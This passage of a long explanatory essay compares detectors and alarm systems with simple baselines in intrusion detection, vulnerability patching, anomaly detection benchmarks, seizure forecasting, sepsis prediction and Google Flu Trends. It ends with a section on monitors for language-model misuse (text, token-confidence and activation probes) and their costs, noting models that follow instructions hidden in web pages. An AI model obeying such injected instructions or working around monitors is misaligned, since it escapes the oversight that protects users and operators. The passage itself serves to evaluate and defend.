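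Axelsson aimed for a precision above 50% because a security officer who finds mostly false alarms will stop looking at them. Nobody had tested this with intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that even 50% false alarms was too many. Several published detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times what this target allowed, so only between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of their alarms would be real. The best detectors came close to the target, but mostly in tests with simulated traffic or attacks similar to those they had encountered before.

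The workload depends on the unit being counted. If the detector judges ten records at a time, it handles 100,000 cases a day, two of which are intrusions, so the base rate is still 2 in 100,000. The same false-alarm rate now produces one false alarm a day instead of ten. If a vendor quotes a rate without the unit, the buyer can't estimate the workload.

Axelsson also described a check that amounts to a semi-automatic alarm. Suppose an existing detector catches 70% of intrusions at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Ignoring half of its alarms at random would halve both rates, to 35% and 1 in 200,000, without further analysis. A new detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 200,000 must therefore catch more than 35% of intrusions to outperform this random rule.

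### When a detector is worth having

In Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, the test is expected cost. They reject a required false-alarm rate like Axelsson's as a way to judge detectors, and also the AUROC, because neither takes account of both the base rate and the cost of mistakes. Let k be the cost of a missed intrusion divided by the cost of a false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Measured in false alarms, the expected cost per case is

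min(k × b × (1 − R), (1 − b) × (1 − F)) + min(k × b × R, (1 − b) × F).

The first "min" covers cases when the detector is silent. The administrator can do nothing and miss any intrusions, or respond anyway and risk disturbing harmless users. The second covers alarms, which the administrator can ignore or answer. Each "min" takes the option with the smaller loss.

If ignoring costs less in both parts, the total is k × b, the cost of never responding. If responding costs less in both, the total is 1 − b, the cost of always responding. In either case, the detector does not change the decision. It has value only when following it costs less than both rules. Weather forecasting uses the same cost-loss comparison, but assigns costs to actions instead of errors.

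Ulvila and Gaffney applied this to a detector modelled on one from a large 1998 test that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency. They assumed that a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. On that assumption, the detector is useful only when the share of sessions that are intrusions is between about one in 15 million and one in 140. Below that range, the administrator should ignore every alarm, and above it, treat every session as an intrusion.

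The 1998 test fell well inside them, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 simulated network sessions in one day. At its best setting, the detector has a recall of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 15 in 100,000. The daily costs, in units of one false alarm, are roughly:

- 21,500 for never responding (43 misses at 500 each)
- 660,000 for always responding
- 6,100 for following the detector (12 misses and 99 false alarms).

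The detector catches 31 intrusions with about 130 alarms, a precision of 24%. That precision is poor by Axelsson's standard, but the detector saves more than 70% of the cost of doing nothing. With k = 500, an alarm is worth answering if the chance that it is real is more than 1 in 501.

The formula assumes that somebody answers every alarm, which Axelsson doubted. If tired staff answered only half of the alarms, chosen at random, the cost would rise to about 13,800, still well below 21,500. Expected cost is the better test, provided that the formula uses the combined recall of the detector and its human readers. Its weak point is k, because companies rarely share what intrusions cost them, and the value of 500 was only an illustration.

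Ulvila and Gaffney also found that a detector can be worth buying even if it performs worse than another. Their second detector caught fewer intrusions and raised more false alarms than the first at every setting. Yet responding to an alarm from either one cut the expected cost from about 0.009 to 0.005 per session, because each caught intrusions that the other missed. The calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, which is optimistic if both rely on the same traces. Even so, a buyer who already has a free alarm rule should test a new detector in combination with that rule as well as against it.

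### Patching every published flaw

Security teams have a real automatic alarm rule, which is to patch everything. The publication of any software flaw triggers the alarm, and the team installs the fix. If only published flaws count as cases, this is also the always-alarm rule. It gives no protection against flaws that attackers discover first.

If 100,000 flaws were published in a year and attackers exploited 1.4% of them, patching everything would fix 1,400 exploited flaws and 98,600 others. The rule's precision would be 1.4%, or about one useful fix in 71. Patching everything costs less than patching nothing if the damage from an exploited flaw is more than about 71 times the cost of installing a fix.

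Few organisations can keep up with every fix, so many use a severity cutoff. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10, and a common policy is to fix those that score 7 or more. The score measures how bad an attack could be, but gives little indication of whether anyone will attempt one. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and its scores are free to use.

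Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025) compares the two on about 239,000 published flaws, using records of attacks over the following 30 days. The company helped create EPSS and maintains it, so it is not neutral. It calls alarm volume "effort", recall "coverage" and precision "efficiency". The first two rows of this table follow from its figures.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
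|---|---|---|---|
| Patch everything | 100% | 100% | about 4% |
| Patch about half at random | 50.7% | 50.7% | about 4% |
| Patch if CVSS is 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| Patch by EPSS, same coverage | 6% | 74.6% | 47% |

The 4% is the base rate, the share of all flaws that are exploited. Effort times efficiency gives the share that are both patched and exploited, and dividing this by the coverage gives the base rate. This is higher than the 1.4% assumed above, and at this rate about one fix in 25 is useful.

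For every 1,000 published flaws, attackers exploit about 40. The severity cutoff and EPSS each catch about 30 of these, but the severity cutoff takes 507 fixes and EPSS takes 60. The severity cutoff therefore catches only about 1.5 times as many exploited flaws as fixing the same number at random, while EPSS catches about 12 times as many. If every fix takes the same effort and every exploited flaw does the same damage, the severity cutoff is never the best choice here, however effort is weighed against damage. Severe flaws may do more damage, which is the best argument for using CVSS alongside EPSS.

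Patching everything is harder to rule out. Applying all 1,000 fixes instead of the 60 chosen by EPSS takes 940 more fixes and closes about ten more exploited flaws, or more than 90 fixes for each. An organisation that would rather apply that many fixes than suffer one break-in should go beyond this EPSS cutoff. It could lower the cutoff in steps and stop when finding the next exploited flaw takes too many fixes. For the most critical systems, it might end up patching everything.

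A 2026 product page from Empirical Security gives similar figures for the severity rules. A cutoff of 7 requires 50.5% effort for 76.8% coverage, with an efficiency of 5.1%. A cutoff of 9 requires 14.4% effort for 40.4% coverage, with an efficiency of 9.5%. The company's paid model, Radiant, covers 95.4% for the same effort as the cutoff of 9. That margin is large, but the severity cutoff is a weak baseline. Because EPSS is free, customers need to know how much Radiant improves on it.

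The fifth version of EPSS came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data and about 0.025 for random guessing. The announcement gives no figures for effort, coverage or efficiency, so it doesn't show how many fixes the new version would save.

A stricter test of EPSS would compare it with persistence, a baseline from weather forecasting that predicts no change. Empirical Security sees attacks on about 12,000 different flaws every month. If these are mostly the same flaws from one month to the next, anyone with the list could do very well by patching whatever attackers exploited last month, and a model could get a high score largely by repeating the list. The comparison of version 4 with the severity cutoff does not rule this out.

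### When one alarm counts as a hundred

Choosing a weak baseline makes a detector look better than it is. A bad scoring rule can be even more misleading, because it can give random alarms the best score. This happened in time-series anomaly detection, where programs monitor a stream of measurements, such as server load or pipe pressure, and flag points that seem abnormal.

Researchers in this field usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

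F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is low. It equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Anomalies often last for many points, and one alert may be enough to make an engineer look. In 2018 Xu and colleagues therefore introduced "point adjustment", which treats every point in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. Each flagged point outside these stretches still counts as a separate false alarm.

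Suppose a recording has 10,000 points, including 10 anomalies of 100 points each, and a program raises an alarm at random on 2% of points. On average it flags 20 of the 1,000 anomalous points and 180 of the 9,000 normal ones. Its precision is 10%, its recall is 2%, and its F1 is 0.03.

With point adjustment, one alarm anywhere in an anomaly makes all of its points count as hits. The program has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of raising at least one alarm in 100 points, so about 867 anomalous points now count as hits. It still raises 180 false alarms.

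| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 20 | 867 |
| False alarms | 180 | 180 |
| Misses | 980 | 133 |
| Precision | 10% | 83% |
| Recall | 2% | 87% |
| F1 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

The program doesn't use the data, but its score looks excellent. Longer anomalies inflate the score further. If the 1,000 anomalous points formed a single stretch, random alarms on 0.5% of points would score about 0.97.

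Counting an anomaly as caught after one alarm is reasonable, but counting one lucky alarm as 100 hits is a problem when a false alarm counts as only one mistake. If each caught anomaly counted as one hit, the program would have about 9 hits, 180 false alarms and an F1 of 0.09.

Statisticians had already worked out how well chance does under a generous rule of this kind. Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban (2010), in *Targeted Event Detection*, count an event as caught if an alarm comes within W time steps of its start, because a later alarm is useless (timing matters in a similar way for monitors of language models). They compare detectors with a "proverbial monkey" that ignores the data and raises an alarm with probability α at each step. The monkey's false-alarm rate is α, and its recall is

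1 − (1 − α)^W.

With a window of 20 steps and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monkey catches 64% of events. In one of their simulations, a standard statistical test did worse than the monkey at moderate false-alarm rates, even though it extracted some information from the data. The test's alarms came in clumps, and several alarms during one event count as only one detection. The monkey's alarms were more spread out, so they caught more events. Plotting the monkey's curve next to a point-adjusted score would have revealed the problem.

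### Random scores against published detectors

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, made this comparison with seven published detectors, most of them neural networks. They used five common datasets, from two water-supply test systems (SWaT and WADI), two NASA spacecraft projects (MSL and SMAP) and a set of servers (SMD). One baseline gave each point a random score. Another was a simple rule that flags a point when the sensor readings leading up to it are large.

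The table shows F1 scores. "Best detector" is whichever of the seven did best on that dataset and measure.

| Dataset | Best detector, adjusted | Random, adjusted | Best detector, plain | Large readings, plain | Random, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.810 | 0.781 | 0.216 |
| WADI | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.570 | 0.353 | 0.109 |
| MSL | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.217 | 0.239 | 0.190 |
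| SMAP | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| SMD | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.080 |

With point adjustment, random numbers beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. The exception was SMD, where the anomalies are rarer and last only about 90 points on average, so a random alarm is less likely to fall within one.

Random numbers get plain F1 scores of 0.190 on MSL and 0.227 on SMAP, the same as the always-alarm rule. That rule has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b ÷ (1 + b), where b is 10.5% in MSL and 12.8% in SMAP. The scores match because Kim and colleagues chose the best threshold for every method after the fact, and the best threshold for random numbers flags nearly everything. Several of the published detectors scored between 0.19 and 0.24 on these two datasets, hardly better than the always-alarm rule.

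The rule based on large readings needs no training and is much harder to beat. It outscored all seven detectors on MSL and came close to the best one on SWaT and SMD. An untrained neural network did about as well, because its output is near zero, so its error is about as large as the reading itself. Kim and colleagues write that one detector, GDN, beat these baselines on every dataset, but in their own results it was behind on MSL. It led by a large margin on WADI.

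They proposed using the untrained network or the raw readings as the standard baseline. They also proposed a stricter adjustment, PA%K, which credits a whole stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of it. In the example with 10,000 points, a K of 20 would return the random program's F1 to about 0.03, because random alarms on 2% of points almost never cover a fifth of an anomaly. However, a high K can penalize a good detector for not flagging points that look normal, because labels are often rough and labelled anomalies include some such points.

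### One-line rules

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the datasets and called a problem trivial if one line of basic MATLAB code could solve it. The line could use operations such as a mean or a difference, but no ready-made learning algorithm. A typical line flags a point if the jump from the previous point exceeds the sum of a moving average of recent jumps, a multiple of their spread, and a constant.

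Lines of code like these solved 316 of the 367 series (86.1%) in Yahoo's collection, the most cited in the field. More than half of the series, 193, needed only a fixed threshold. In about half of the NASA examples, the anomaly differed from normal values by several orders of magnitude. In others, a varying signal suddenly became constant, which a program can detect by checking whether three values in a row are the same.

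Wu and Keogh searched for the best constants for these one-line rules separately for each series, using the correct answers. This gave the rules a large advantage, so the 86.1% doesn't measure how well they would do on new data. Kagan's alarm rule for Greek earthquakes had the same weakness. But Wu and Keogh didn't recommend the rules as detectors. If one threshold separates the anomalies from everything else, then separating them with a complicated model is very little evidence of the model's ability.

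They found other faults too. In some NASA series, more than half of the test data was one long anomaly. In one Yahoo series, only one of two almost identical dips was labeled an anomaly. A detector that found both would have lost points, so a perfect score would mean that it had missed one.

Their remedy was a new collection, the UCR Anomaly Archive, in which each of the 250 series has exactly one anomaly. A detector only has to locate it, with one guess per series, so it can't gain anything by scattering alarms. Its score is the share of series in which it guesses correctly.

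### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since changed many of these practices. TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark, corrected faulty labels and made VUS-PR its main measure. VUS-PR averages precision over all levels of recall and then over several tolerances for alarms that come slightly early or late. *RATFM* (2025), which presents a detector built on a large pretrained model, reports VUS-PR and omits point-adjusted F1 because it hinders fair comparison. *PaAno* (2026) uses TSB-AD without point adjustment. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes robustness to random alarms as a criterion for choosing a measure.

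The new measures had mostly passed tests run by their own inventors. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, ran a more independent test using programs with no skill at detecting anomalies. Some gave each point a random score, some produced a score that wandered at random, and others produced spikes at random places or at regular intervals. For each series in the UCR archive, Lyu took the best result from six real detectors and checked whether a program without skill could reach 90% of it.

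A single attempt rarely succeeded. Researchers often run a program several times with different random seeds and report the best result, so Lyu also scored the unskilled programs on the best of several attempts. The table shows the share of series on which they reached 90%.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
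| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Affiliation F1 gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly, and is so lenient that a typical random score gets 0.68. VUS-ROC is related to the AUROC, on which a wandering score can get 0.9 if it happens to be high at the only anomaly in the series. Independent random numbers would stay close to 0.5, because 100 of them average out. Luck matters much less on VUS-PR, because random alarms have a precision near the base rate, which is 0.34% in a typical series of the archive, and a few lucky draws don't raise it much. On five other benchmarks, random scores did poorly on measures based on precision and recall in nearly every case. The exception was a collection called NAB, where they did well only after many attempts.

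The best-of-41 figures are a worst case because Lyu picked the luckiest attempt separately for each series. A researcher who picked one seed for all 250 series would gain far less, since bad luck on some would offset good luck on others. The six real detectors were also older methods, such as nearest neighbours and isolation forests, so stronger ones might have scored higher.

Lyu recommends that researchers report a single run or state how many they tried, and prefer measures based on precision and recall. Even with a better measure, detectors still need to be compared with a baseline. On the spacecraft data, the rule that flags large readings would have made the published detectors look weak even under plain F1.

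## Medical warnings and disease forecasts, 2003 to 2026

Random alarms can also look impressive in medicine if each warning lasts long enough. Researchers have long tried to predict epileptic seizures from the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. By 2003, several groups had reported that they could predict seizures 20 minutes or more ahead. Most had tested their methods on a few short recordings from just before seizures. Tests on these recordings measure how many seizures a method catches, but not how often it raises false alarms.

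### Predicting seizures by chance

Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues (2003), in *The seizure prediction characteristic*, argued that the test should depend on what the patient will do after an alarm. A swimmer needs time to leave the pool, while an implanted device that stimulates the brain may need only seconds. They therefore set three limits:

- a false-alarm budget, here the highest acceptable number of false alarms per hour
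- the prediction horizon, which is the shortest useful time between an alarm and the start of the warning window
- the length of the warning window, during which the seizure should occur.

A tester makes the method as sensitive as the budget allows, then measures its recall. The "seizure prediction characteristic" is this recall at each combination of the three limits.

The recall has to be clearly higher than that of alarms that ignore the EEG. If random alarms come at a rate of f per hour and the window lasts W hours, the chance that at least one alarm covers a given seizure is

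1 − e^(−f × W).

This is the formula for the alarm-raising monkey from anomaly detection, with infinitely short time steps. Periodic alarms have higher recall because their windows don't overlap until they cover the whole day. Their recall is f × W, up to 100%.

With one false alarm per hour and a 50-minute window, f × W is 0.83. Random alarms then catch 57% of seizures, and periodic alarms, such as a timer that rings every hour, catch 83%.

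Random or periodic alarms catch far fewer seizures when windows are shorter and fewer false alarms are allowed. Winterhalder and colleagues tested the dynamical similarity index, which compares current brain activity with a quiet stretch from the same patient. Their recordings covered 582 hours and 88 seizures in 21 patients. With a 30-minute window and between 1 and 3.6 false alarms allowed per day, the method caught 21% to 42% of seizures, compared with 2% to 8% for random or periodic alarms.

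The method had skill, but few patients could have tolerated its false alarms. The recordings came from hospital wards where doctors had reduced the patients' medication, which makes seizures far more frequent. At home, similar patients have about three seizures a month. If a recall of 42% carried over, each month a patient would get about 1.3 correct alarms and 108 false ones, and would spend about 54 hours waiting for seizures that did not occur.

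Dana and Ahmed (2026), in *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting*, used the random formula to judge a combination of eight machine-learning models. They tested it on each of 24 sets of recordings after training it on the other 23. With a 30-minute window, recall averaged 72.8% at 1.25 false alarms per hour, while random alarms at the same rates would average 44.6%. The system caught 97 of the 141 seizures, against about 60 expected from random alarms, a difference far too large to be luck.

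Periodic alarms are a harder baseline to beat. If issued at each patient's false-alarm rate, they would catch about 84 of the 141 seizures, which removes roughly two thirds of the system's lead. One patient received two false alarms an hour, each lasting 30 minutes, so an alarm was active almost all the time. The system caught all five of that patient's seizures, but the always-alarm rule would have caught them too.

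The system also exceeded its limit of one false alarm per hour. Dana and Ahmed had chosen the threshold to meet that limit on other patients. When they instead tuned it to meet the limit on the test patients' own data, recall fell from 74% to 61% in the 20 sets without an unusual share of pre-seizure data. A real user could not do this tuning, because it requires knowing when the seizures will happen.

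### The Napkin method

Patients can also guess their risk from how often they have had seizures lately. In *Rigorous evaluation of five models for e-diary-only seizure forecasting*, Chang, Moss and colleagues (2026) made this the baseline for five models that predict seizures from patients' diaries. The baseline is the share of the past 90 days with at least one seizure, so someone with nine such days gets a forecast of 10% for tomorrow. This is the equivalent, for one person, of a climatology forecast in meteorology. Chang and colleagues call it the Napkin method because the calculation fits on the back of a napkin.

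Chang and colleagues trained and tuned the models on 4,400 diaries, then tested them on 1,101 others and on 36 patients whom they had followed more closely. No model beat the Napkin method on all three measures, which included the AUROC. The models would have looked better under the usual comparison with chance. When the researchers shuffled the forecasts to make that comparison, one neural network had a significantly better AUROC than chance for 53% of the 1,101 patients, compared with 44% for the Napkin method.

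Their strict standard required a model to beat the Napkin method on every measure, for patients with both rare and frequent seizures. Some models beat it on single measures. However, beating the Napkin method would not necessarily make a model good, because all the methods had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5 on the larger set of diaries, and Chang and colleagues do not consider the Napkin method accurate enough for decisions about safety. Diaries also miss many seizures, which limits any method that relies on them.

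Other seizure forecasts have benefited from future data, which would not be available in real use. Many of them look for cycles in brain activity that last days or weeks, and the usual method of extracting a cycle at a given moment also uses recordings from later days. *Seizure forecasting with epilepsy cycles* (2026) compares this method with one that uses only past data, in 18 patients with implanted devices. With only past data, the median area under the curve for hourly forecasts fell from 0.76 to 0.63, the time under alarm rose from 35% to 60%, and daily forecasts no longer beat chance.

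Researchers also disagree about what counts as chance. According to Omnicuris, a medical education site, Andrzejak and colleagues showed in 2026 that random forecasts of random seizure times can reach a recall of 79% with alarms on for only 42% of the time. Alarms that are on at random for 42% of the time should have an average recall of 42%. But random sequences of seizures often seem to have cycles, and a simple test can mistake these for real ones. Andrzejak and colleagues recommend testing a forecast against several models of chance.

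In *Seizure forecasting*, Karoly, Stirling and colleagues (2026) write that seizure risk follows identifiable rhythms but that clinical use remains limited. Karoly's laboratory supplied one of the five models that performed worse than the Napkin method. Goldenholz, who helped test those models, is a co-author of the review.

### Net benefit

None of these comparisons weighs a missed seizure against a needless warning. Decision curve analysis, now common in medicine, weighs these two kinds of error against each other. It starts from the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment (Vickers and Elkin, 2006).

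This threshold shows how the patient weighs needless treatment against untreated illness. If the threshold is 10%, treating ten people with that risk would help one and needlessly burden nine, and the patient considers that exchange about even. For this patient, one needless treatment is therefore one ninth as bad as leaving one ill person untreated. For a threshold t, the ratio is t/(1 − t). The threshold is equivalent to the cost-loss ratio in weather forecasting.

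With base rate b, recall R and false-alarm rate F,

net benefit = b × R − (1 − b) × F × t/(1 − t).

The first term is the share of patients who are ill and get treatment. The second subtracts the share who are treated needlessly, weighted by how harmful the patient considers needless treatment relative to the benefit of needed treatment. "Treat none" has a net benefit of 0. "Treat all" has a recall and a false-alarm rate of 1, so its net benefit is b − (1 − b) × t/(1 − t), which falls to 0 when the threshold t equals the base rate b. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit at each threshold, alongside the lines for these two rules.

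Suppose a disease has a base rate of 2%, and a model for detecting it has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Among 10,000 patients, 200 are ill. The model flags 160 of them, along with 980 of the 9,800 healthy patients. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 patients.

| Threshold | Treat none | Treat all | Model | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 180 | 158 | Treat all |
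| 1% | 0 | 101 | 150 | Model |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 140 | Model |
| 5% | 0 | −316 | 108 | Model |
| 10% | 0 | −889 | 51 | Model |
| 20% | 0 | −2,250 | −85 | Treat none |

A net benefit of 108 is as good as treating 108 ill patients and no healthy ones. To find where the model overtakes "treat all", write w for t/(1 − t):

0.016 − 0.098w > 0.02 − 0.98w

0.882w > 0.004

w > 0.0045, which means t > 0.45%.

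Treating everyone reaches the 40 ill patients whom the model misses, but it also adds 8,820 needless treatments, about 220 for each of those patients. Only a patient who would accept that ratio, perhaps because the drug is very mild, should ignore the model and take the treatment anyway. The model beats "treat none" as long as the threshold is below the model's precision of 14%.

If an alarm costs C and averts a loss L, net benefit is the average saving over never acting, divided by L − C. Peirce proposed this kind of average profit per prediction in 1884, before it was called net benefit, when scoring Finley's tornado forecasts.

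### Objections to net benefit

Patients disagree about the threshold, which critics call subjective, so the curve covers a range of thresholds. A doctor only needs to know whether the model has the highest line at the thresholds most reasonable patients would choose. For a fair test, researchers should name that range before they see the results, because almost any model has the highest line at some threshold.

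Vickers et al. (2023) discuss sampling error in connection with confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. If the model's recall of 80% came from 8 out of 10 ill patients, its true recall could plausibly be 50%, and it would then beat "treat all" only above a threshold of 1.1%. Under decision theory, a doctor who has to decide today should still choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant, because withholding treatment is a decision too. This is right for a single choice between options that are already available, but a hospital that could collect more data before buying a model has good reason to consider the uncertainty.

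Net benefit also depends on the base rate. If the disease affected 0.2% of patients instead of 2%, the same model would beat "treat none" only below a threshold of 1.6%. Results from a hospital are therefore hard to apply to a general practice, but a measure that did not reflect the difference in base rates would be worse.

The formula omits the burden of the test itself, but a user can subtract it. If doctors would perform a blood test on at most 200 people to find one who is ill, the burden of testing everyone is 1/200, or 50 per 10,000 patients. At a threshold of 10%, subtracting this would reduce the model's net benefit from 51 to 1.

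Like the scores for financial crisis warnings, a standard decision curve compares a model only with rules that ignore the evidence, in this case "treat all" and "treat none". Suppose a doctor already flags every patient with a fever, which picks out 70% of the ill and 8% of the healthy (invented figures). This rule has a higher net benefit than the model at thresholds above about 9%, and it beats "treat none" up to 15%. A chart without the fever rule would still show the model as useful up to 14%. The method also allows researchers to plot the fever rule.

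### Sepsis and the clinician's suspicion

The simple rule for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is to watch what the doctors are doing. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells patient-record software, offers a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from those records every 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more out of 100 raises an alarm.

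Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at that hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They scored the model several times, each time ignoring all predictions made after a certain point.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
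| Before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | – | 5.9% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis, so it is weak evidence about prediction. Researchers usually stop counting scores when the patient meets the formal criteria, as in the second row. But clinicians often act sooner. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, they had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis). These orders are the "signs of treatment" in the last row.

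An order for a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, can trigger an automatic sepsis alarm, much as a strong earthquake can trigger an automatic earthquake alarm. A hospital that sent a warning after every such order would catch many real cases, but the warnings would be nearly useless because they would go to the clinicians who had just placed the orders. An alarm after an earthquake can at least remind people to stay out of a damaged house, but a sepsis warning provides new information only if it comes before the clinician suspects sepsis.

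Epic's sepsis model uses antibiotics as an input, so it can pick up the clinician's suspicion directly. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024), Tjandra explains that data from after the clinician suspects sepsis can make a model look strong without helping clinicians. Before any sign of treatment, the precision of Epic's model was about equal to the base rate, which is what random alarms would achieve.

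Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic data and past visits, leaving out anything clinicians had ordered. Its AUROC was 0.60 before patients met the criteria, close to the 0.62 of Epic's model. Before any sign of treatment, it was 0.51, compared with 0.47 for Epic's model. The AUROC of Epic's model thus fell further when it could no longer use clinicians' decisions, but neither model predicted sepsis at that stage.

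Part of the drop occurs because the records contain less information early in a stay. The median number of orders on file was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria. When Kamran and colleagues compared stays with similar amounts of data, the model still did worse before treatment, though the gap narrowed as the data increased.

The method of scoring may also have lowered the model's AUROC in the second row, because it used each stay's highest score in the period under study. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while a typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and had far more chances to get a high score. A study of old records also cannot identify the patients whom clinicians would have overlooked, for whom a warning matters most.

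However, evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when clinicians had the model.

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a newer tool, was the first AI software for sepsis that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized for sale. Its study enrolled only patients for whom a clinician had already ordered a blood culture, at five US institutions between 2017 and 2022. The tool can't warn clinicians before they suspect an infection, but its developers also can't credit it with raising that suspicion, because every patient in the study was already suspected of having one. The baseline for such a tool is whatever doctors would otherwise do for these patients, which may be to treat all of them.

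### Google Flu Trends and last week's figures

In 2008 Google Flu Trends began estimating flu levels in the United States from Google searches. It was meant to provide estimates sooner than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects reports from doctors and publishes them with a delay of a week or more. Google's engineers searched 50 million queries for those that best matched the CDC's past figures, and used 45 of them to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness.

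The first version of Google Flu Trends had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures in its initial test, but it missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the model, and the new version overestimated flu levels in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

CDC figures that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Google did. In a comparison that ran until September 2013, Google's average error was 0.49 percentage points, while a statistical model that used only earlier CDC figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.31.

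Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested the simplest possible baseline, which predicts that the share of visits that are for flu will be the same this week as last week. Weather forecasters call this baseline persistence, and it needs only one data point. They compared it with everything Google Flu Trends published from March 2007 to August 2015, the year Google shut it down.

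| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Last week's official figure | 0.20 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |
| Figure from the same week a year earlier | 0.73 |

The comparison was slightly unfair to Google because the table uses the CDC's final figures, which were revised as late reports arrived and were not available at the time. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with the first published figures where these were available. The error of the one-point rule rose to 0.27 and Google's to 0.42, so the rule was still clearly more accurate.

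*Transparent modelling of influenza incidence* attributes the success of using the latest figure as the forecast partly to simplicity. A model with many variables can learn patterns from past seasons that no longer hold, while the latest figure reflects a new outbreak within a week. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, doubts that simplicity is the reason and argues that the paper confuses it with adaptability, which a more complicated model can also have. But Castle agrees that forecasters should routinely test complex models against simple rules. *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* adds a rule that projects the latest trend forward instead of repeating the latest level.

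Google's flu estimates were less accurate than last week's figure, but they were still useful when combined with past flu levels. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) reports that adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the average error on new data by 16% to 53%, depending on how much history the model used. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Google's estimates with a model that used the official and Google figures from the previous three weeks. The corrected estimates were closer to the final figures than the CDC's first reports were. Google's engineers could have achieved most of this gain by including last week's figure in their model.

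Average error is also only one way to judge a flu forecast. Used as an alarm, the one-point rule warns of high flu levels this week if they were high last week. It will be right most of the time because flu seasons last for months, but it can never warn of a rise before the official figures show one. A health department that wants to open extra clinics in time most needs warning of the few weeks when flu starts to spread. A search-based model that reliably detected those weeks earlier could be useful even if it were worse on average. Google Flu Trends also failed to do this in 2009, when it missed the start of the swine flu outbreak.

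## Monitors for misuse and failures of language models, 2023 to 2026

Companies that run language models also look for rare harm in a huge stream of ordinary cases. Some users ask for help with hacking or weapons. Sometimes the model fails, such as by getting stuck in a loop or following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A monitor is a program that watches for such cases and can block a reply, stop the model or alert a human.

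### What the monitors read

The simplest monitors check the text of the user's message, the model's reply or both. Others measure the model's confidence in each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. They can do this because a language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate.

A third kind of monitor reads activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads and writes. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and turns the sum into a score. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's monitors, estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model that reads the same text needs about 8 billion.

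Several rules that need no training compete with these monitors:

- a keyword filter
- a length limit, which flags every reply that runs past a set number of tokens
- a plain prompt, which asks a general model whether a message is harmful
- the always-alarm rule.

The plain prompt is free to build but the most expensive of these to run. Checking every message with a second model as capable as the first can double the cost of a service.

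### Asking a general model

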